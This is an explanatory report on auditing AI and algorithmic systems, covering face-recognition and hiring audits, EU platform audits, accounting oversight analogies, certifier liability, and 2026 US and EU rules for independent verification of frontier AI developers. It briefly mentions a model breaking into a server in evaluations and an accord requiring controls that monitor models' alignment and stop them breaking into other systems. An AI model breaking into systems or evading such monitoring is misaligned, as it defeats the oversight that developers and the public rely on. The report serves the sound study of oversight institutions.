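| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
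| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products substantially. Even IBM, the worst of the three, performed better in the follow-up audit than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* and tested their own products, so general awareness of the problem doesn't seem to have been enough to make them fix it.

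The comparison covers only five companies, though, and nobody chose at random which ones to name. Amazon and Kairos also have no earlier scores. If Amazon's error rate had been 60% in 2017, it would have improved nearly as much as Face++ without being named. The named companies may already have been working on the problem. They also knew what kind of test to expect and could have focused on it, so their products may have improved less on ordinary photographs than on the test.

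Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, credit *Gender Shades* with meaningful improvements to working products and with helping to establish AI auditing as a field. The audit used only the products' answers to photographs, so it didn't need the companies' cooperation. The fault it found was embarrassing and easy to demonstrate, and the companies could reduce it without giving up the product. Many findings about AI don't have all of these advantages. A more accurate product can also do more harm if, for example, the police use it for surveillance.

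### An audit with the company's help

Academics from Northeastern University audited the hiring company pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. pymetrics said that it checked its models for bias before using them and rejected any with an impact ratio below 0.8. The academics examined the source code and data to check this, and concluded that the software did what the company said.

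An outsider with only a browser could not have established this. But the audit examined only the company's own safeguard. It did not cover whether playing these games well is related to job performance, or whether the games put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The audit would not have helped an applicant rejected because of an irrelevant game, however fairly the software treated men and women.

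The funding made critics more suspicious of this narrow scope. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the resulting paper, had eight authors, four of whom worked for the company. The grant's terms protected the academics from pressure to change their findings, but an honest answer to such a narrow question was likely to please the company anyway.

The two cases don't show whether cooperative or hostile audits produce more change, because the pymetrics audit largely confirmed that a safeguard worked, which left less to fix. If it had found a serious fault, the company's engineers could have started fixing it immediately with the auditors' help, whereas the companies in *Gender Shades* first had to work out why their products were failing.

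### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors a stronger position than New York's law does. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an outside audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Unless it is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

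The platform then has a month to respond. It must adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't and what it will do instead, and it must publish both the audit and its response. New York's law doesn't require a response, so an employer there can post a bad result without commenting on it.

Large accounting firms do most of the published audits. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on how these audits should sample content, lists EY's reports on Facebook, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and five Google services. EY also audited Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Birhane and colleagues class even these firms as internal auditors, because the platforms hire them.

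The number of negative opinions is a poor guide to how well platforms behave, because failing a single duty is enough for a negative opinion overall. A platform has dozens of duties, some important and some minor, so two platforms with negative opinions could have very different problems. The conclusions on each duty are more useful, if auditors test the same duty in similar ways.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and examined the platforms' algorithms in little technical depth. One of the duties it looked at requires platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on a profile of the user. An auditor could check that the setting exists and read the company's description of it. A more demanding auditor would create test accounts, switch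 profiling off and see whether the recommendations still followed each account's past behaviour. Both might give a "positive" opinion, but only the second would know whether the setting worked. The paper recommends this kind of test with simulated users.

Auditors are supposed to aim for a "reasonable level of assurance" about every duty, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). How much testing this takes is largely a matter of judgement. Under the draft rules described in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, auditors were to consider how likely a breach was, how likely the platform's controls were to miss it, and how likely the audit was to miss it. Two careful auditors could estimate these risks differently and so do very different amounts of work.

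The main cases against platforms have so far not depended on the audits. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed an investigation that began two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. The Commission opened a case against the shopping site Temu in October 2024, weeks after the Act's strictest duties began to apply to it. The audits may still have given officials useful evidence later, and some platforms may have fixed problems to avoid an investigation. But a negative audit opinion doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

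### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and a selection of audits by other kinds of organisation. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability that auditors want. The outcomes they could document varied with who did the audit:

| Auditor | Documented outcomes |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, with press coverage and occasional changes to the system |
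| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, changes to the system |
| Civil society groups | Successful lawsuits, press coverage, suspended or abandoned systems |
| Government bodies | Fines and new standards |
| Law firms | Changed or abandoned systems, disclosure of secret contracts |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated, though one set a precedent for policy |

Most of the law firms' successes came from Foxglove, a British nonprofit that takes cases for people with little power. It helped reverse the use of an algorithm to set A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled exams, and helped stop the Home Office from using another to sort visa applications. In each case, Foxglove had a specific demand and could go to court if the government refused.

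Academic audits rarely make concrete demands. Only 14% of abstracts for studies of products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability. Academic audits tended to produce the most visible changes when they publicly named their target and attracted reporters, activists or regulators.

This fits *Gender Shades*, but it covers only visible impact. If a consultancy privately tells a client about a fault and the client fixes it, there may be no public record. Campaigners and journalists also choose cases where they expect to find something bad, so their audits might have more effect than a routine check even if they were no more persuasive. Birhane and colleagues also counted press coverage as an impact, which is generous because coverage doesn't itself fix the problem.

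Regulators can combine an investigation with a penalty. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The paper also cites a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", where a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable without changing anything. An employer in New York could do this by advertising that its tool had "passed" a bias audit, although the law has no pass mark.

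An audit is more likely to matter if someone has decided beforehand what will happen after a bad result. For example, an employer could agree that if an impact ratio for its hiring tool falls below 0.8, it will suspend the tool until someone has investigated. This would also make the employer's choice of measure more contentious, since more would depend on it.

### Whether audits reduce harm from AI

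Nobody has measured whether AI audits reduce harm. The studies of New York's law count documents and examine their quality. *Actionable Auditing* comes closer because it measures how well products work, but it doesn't track what happened to the people they misclassified. Birhane and colleagues record lawsuits, fines and withdrawn systems, which may or may not have left people better off.

A good study would have to compare similar people or companies with and without audits. The Gujarat experiment did this, and it measured pollution as well as what auditors reported. For hiring, a city could choose at random which employers face a strict audit first. Researchers could then send fictitious applications to all the employers, audited or not, varying only the applicant's apparent sex or race, and see who gets an interview.

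This would be expensive but possible. Suppose strict audits raised the share of women invited to interview from 8% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 12,000 applications from women to the strictly audited employers and as many to the others. They would need more in practice because decisions by the same employer tend to be similar, and more still to check whether the gap between women and men had narrowed. Economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters have already worked on this scale, sending about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers to study discrimination.

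New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study's results would be a useful baseline, but they could show what audits achieve only if the study also compared tools that had been properly audited with tools that had not.

The same method wouldn't work for the worst dangers from frontier AI, because there are too few developers to compare and a catastrophe might never have happened even without audits. Researchers could still measure some of the steps between an audit and its effect on risk. They could plant known faults in a test system and count how many an audit team finds, then record how many the developer fixes within three months and whether the fixes still work after the next model release.

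## Rules and institutions that check the auditors

Most readers of an audit report can't judge the auditor's work, so they need some other reason to trust it. In accounting, governments and professional bodies license auditors and inspect their work, and investors can sue them. AI has only parts of this system so far. Its main tools address different failures:

| Tool | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
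|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Auditors judge the same claim by different tests | Can lock in immature methods |
| Accreditation | Firms without the skill or independence sell audits | Fees and paperwork that small evaluators struggle to afford |
| Public register | Clients can't tell who is fit to audit, and bad auditors stay in business | May shut out researchers and journalists |
| Inspection of audits | Nobody checks whether the auditor did the work | Takes scarce experts and exposes secrets to more people |
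| Liability | A careless auditor loses little | Auditors avoid hard questions or leave the market |
| Complaints | People who see a bad audit have nowhere to report it | Staff time spent on weak complaints |

### Standards and accreditation

Suppose a model can break into a particular server in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who runs one attempt will probably report that it can't, while one who runs 100 has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A shared standard could set the number of attempts, so that a company couldn't get a better result by choosing an evaluator who runs fewer.

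But a standard can also stop a good auditor from doing more. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance. Some wanted technical standards to make the scope of the work clearer and more consistent. Others had found that standards narrow an audit and the conclusions it can support. The UK's AISI has said the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. For now, standards on how to test and report seem more useful than a pass mark for safety.

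Accreditation is an official body's check that an audit organisation is competent. Groves and colleagues distinguish it from certification, which recognises the skills of individual professionals. Their interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each. Since few people have all three, Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue credentials, and warned that credentials might not improve audits much.

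One kind of AI audit already has an accreditation system. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and national accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against it. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025. A certificate shows evidence of a company's process for managing risk, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous.

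Accreditation could also favour the wrong organisations if it rewards documented procedures more than the ability to find problems. A large accounting firm has a compliance department that can handle the application, while a small nonprofit may have better model testers but nobody to do the paperwork. Accounting firms could then replace nonprofits that are better at auditing.

### A public register

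A register lists the auditors that meet certain conditions, and the body that runs it can remove those that stop meeting them. Registration can be voluntary or a requirement for doing audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's Assembly Bill 1405 bars anyone who isn't on the state's register from offering or conducting an AI audit.

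US accounting offers some evidence that compulsory registration drives out weak auditors. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors of listed companies to register and accept inspections, more than 600 small firms stopped auditing such companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that these firms were lower quality than those that stayed, and that their former clients received better audits from the firms that replaced them. The Act changed many things at once, so registration may not be the only cause.

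A register of auditors is unlikely to help much unless someone looks for reasons to remove people from it. Gujarat's certified auditors showed this when they produced false reports.

A compulsory register could also exclude people unintentionally. If the law defines "AI audit" broadly, an academic who tests a hiring tool without the vendor's permission might have to register first. A consultancy could avoid a narrow definition by calling its work an "assessment". A sensible compromise might be to require registration only for paid audits and audits that the law requires.

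### Inspecting the auditors' work

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years. The inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

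The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors look for risky ones. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

Some of the best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Their local auditors fall under the PCAOB's authority, but for years China and several European countries blocked its inspections. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation.

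More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits, since an auditor who fears an inspector might warn about every client. A later study, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017), makes this explanation less likely. It looked at audit firms after inspectors had found many faults in their audits of clients' financial controls. The firms gave more negative opinions, and the increase was among clients whose accounts contained errors. The firms' fees also rose, probably because they did more work.

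*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings after the inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But price reactions measure what investors believed, and they could have been too trusting.

Inspections have been less useful for telling good audit firms from bad ones. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies didn't appear to treat the PCAOB's reports as a sign of an audit firm's quality. This is likely partly because the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. The policy gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it prevents companies from seeing which firms had them.

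Inspectors can lose their independence too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for some of those audits and altered some of the papers. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

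Nobody has run a similar inspection system for AI audits. There are so few frontier developers that a public inspector could review every major audit instead of a sample. That would be particularly useful where the public can't see the evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

But the inspector would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators and developers. PCAOB inspectors also have detailed auditing standards to check against, which don't exist yet for AI. PCAOB inspectors mainly read the auditor's records, so an AI inspector should also rerun some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

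### Liability and the PIP breast implants

Inspection makes a bad audit more likely to be discovered, and liability increases what the auditor loses if it is. A scandal over French breast implants shows how hard it can be to make a certifier pay damages.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. EU law required PIP to get its certificates from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has approved to check products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which was its auditor throughout the fraud.

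TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system and visited the factory. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder later admitted ordering staff to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

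PIP was insolvent by then, which is one reason patients turned to the certifier. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the question of when a certifier owes patients money to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

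Under the ruling, a certifier that looked less closely was less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years.

Like TÜV Rheinland, an AI auditor could easily review well-written safety policies and make a planned visit without looking at the raw records. A contract or law could prevent this by setting out the minimum work in advance. For example, it could require the auditor to choose its own sample of logs and to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company uses. A court could then judge the auditor's conduct against those specific requirements.

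Liability can also make audits less useful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* reports one commenter's view that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor worried about lawsuits would readily confirm that a company has a safety policy but refuse to say whether the policy is any good, which is the more important question.

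A serious AI accident could also cause far more damage than any evaluator can pay for. As with insurers, the threat of liability therefore stops making evaluators more careful well before damages reach the worst cases. Unlimited liability might persuade nonprofits to stop doing audits. More of them would stay in the market if the law made insurance compulsory and capped liability for all auditors except those who knowingly lie.

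#### Certificates as a shield for the developer

The opposite worry is that audits will protect developers from liability. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have given developers of certified AI systems a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The defence was meant to encourage companies to submit to checks that no law required.

Such a shield could make audits worse as well as more common. A developer that wants protection from lawsuits will prefer the verifier most likely to grant a certificate, and will have little reason to help it find problems. A person harmed by the system would have to contest an official document based on evidence they have never seen. If a state wants to reward developers for being audited, it could let courts treat the audit as one piece of evidence of reasonable care, but only if the developer gave the auditor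 everything relevant. That incentive would be weaker, but it wouldn't reward careless audits.

### A route for complaints

French health inspectors uncovered the PIP fraud in 2010, when reports of unusually frequent ruptures led them to visit the factory. Inspectors can't watch every company, so they depend on people who notice problems and report them. In an AI audit, that might be an engineer who saw the auditor skip a test, or a junior auditor whose manager softened a finding.

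Illinois has created part of such a route. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says the state's new law protects developers' employees who raise safety concerns and creates a way for developers and the public to report safety incidents. These measures concern dangerous AI rather than dishonest auditing, and a good complaints system would also cover the audit firm's own staff. At Andersen, the expert who objected to Enron's accounting had to raise his concerns with the firm itself, which then removed him from the work.

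Some complaints will be mistaken, and others will come from rivals or disappointed employees, so someone has to pay for staff to sort them. Complaints are also a poor substitute for actively checking for problems. New York City waited for complaints about hiring tools and received few.

### The rules so far

In the United States, states have moved first:

| Rule | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
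|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Starts work on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Became law in September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a compulsory register of AI auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing for AI auditors | Enacted in 2026, with a bill possible in early 2027 |

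Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and independent, with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

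The audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so the company writes the rules it is judged by, which is the usual weakness of a compliance review. The ban on a financial interest presumably covers things like shares rather than the audit fee, since few firms would work unpaid. The first audits are due about 18 months after the governor signed the law, which is enough time for about five more major model releases if they keep coming out roughly every 110 days.

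The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them. A developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than a moderate-assurance audit would have cost, although the publicity could cost it much more.

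California began with the auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition reports that SB 813 became law on 9 September and calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to gather working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs. The California Legislature's *SB 813* also has the agency report the groups' findings to legislators, and requires each approved IVO to report every year. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that went further, with a new state commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards and set out how to suspend or remove auditors.

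According to CIO Dive, California's AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. It would complement Illinois's law, which requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California is building such a system but does not yet require frontier developers to hire auditors.

Congress could replace or extend all of this. In June 2026, members of the House circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a part on independent verification.

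#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, much as the medical device rules do. These bodies must be independent of the companies they assess, and most must carry liability insurance. A developer of biometric software, such as face recognition, needs a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. Developers of most other listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can do their own assessments. The duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

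General-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. While the EU was drafting it, Soder and Oueslati (2025) asked in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* why syringes and boilers need an outside check if these models don't. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for a company that searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors.

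The final code, published in July 2025, adopted something close to the first proposal. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 working days. The code specifies the kind of expertise and security an evaluator needs but doesn't set up an accreditation scheme, so the company is the first to judge whether anyone qualified is available.

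### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports the text closely. Each company must have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
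2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The structure is good. It resembles the three lines of defense Schuett recommends, and it gives the outside auditor a way to reach the directors, as the AI Evaluator Forum requested in its letter.

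The terms around it are much weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. The text does say it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

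The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the companies (with SpaceX now representing xAI) and agreed some:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

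Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the companies' promise to hire someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a full audit to a brief monthly check-in.

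The accord also did not define who qualifies as an assessor. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on their work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai also wants reports to state what the assessor left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, says rules would protect careful firms from cheaper rivals that cut corners.

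Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate. Accreditation would help firms like it compete with evaluators such as METR, which are good at testing models but lack the same credentials. The criticism of the accord still seems right, because anyone can check that the definitions are missing. The commercial interest matters more in deciding what the qualifications should be. Desai says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and a fair scheme would have to let both qualify.

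### Private verifiers, a public inspectorate or both

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, which propose very different institutions. Some proposals would approve several private independent verification organizations (IVOs), some would create one semi-independent testing body, and others would have a government agency assess systems before release.

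Supporters of IVOs think private organisations can hire experts and update their methods faster than a government can. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names one supporter, Fathom, as the source of that bill. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares IVOs to accounting firms and Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on toasters that have passed its safety tests.

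Both comparisons have limits. Manufacturers can test a toaster against a fairly stable list of hazards, while a new AI model may have abilities nobody has thought to test. Private accounting firms audited US companies for decades under state licensing and professional standards before Congress created a public board to inspect them in response to the Enron scandal. That history is better evidence for private verifiers with a public inspector than for private verifiers alone.

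A fully public inspectorate would have legal powers and no need to please clients. But it would be hard to find the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues think it might need, and political leaders could weaken the inspectorate by cutting its budget or replacing its head. News From The States (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning what evaluators do.

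In a mixed system, private evaluators would do most audits and a public body would approve and inspect them. This seems the most promising option, but much depends on its design, since PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, also worked within a mixed system. A public body that only checks credentials every few years could approve another certifier like it. The public body would need to reopen finished audits, rerun some of the tests and publish its findings. It should also run the most sensitive tests itself, such as those involving classified information about weapons.

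The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently produce the evaluations themselves or choose who does. Combining the two jobs would mean evaluators no longer depended on the companies for money. It would also give one organisation a lot of power, since an evaluator that fell out of favour with it would lose both accreditation and income. Letting a separate body hear appeals would reduce that risk.

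The Center for Democracy and Technology has set out eight conditions for third-party assessment to work. It also stresses that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, and that experts still disagree about which risks matter most. Accreditation, registers and lawsuits can make auditors more careful and honest, but they can't settle those questions, so an honest auditor using a poor test can still reach the wrong answer.

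Groves and colleagues recommend that the field build strong professional norms, which may matter as much as formal rules. A standard takes years to write, and until it exists, an auditor who finds something unexpected has to decide whether to report it. Doctors and engineers learn from colleagues what their profession considers unacceptable, but AI auditors don't yet have enough shared experience to know this about their own.
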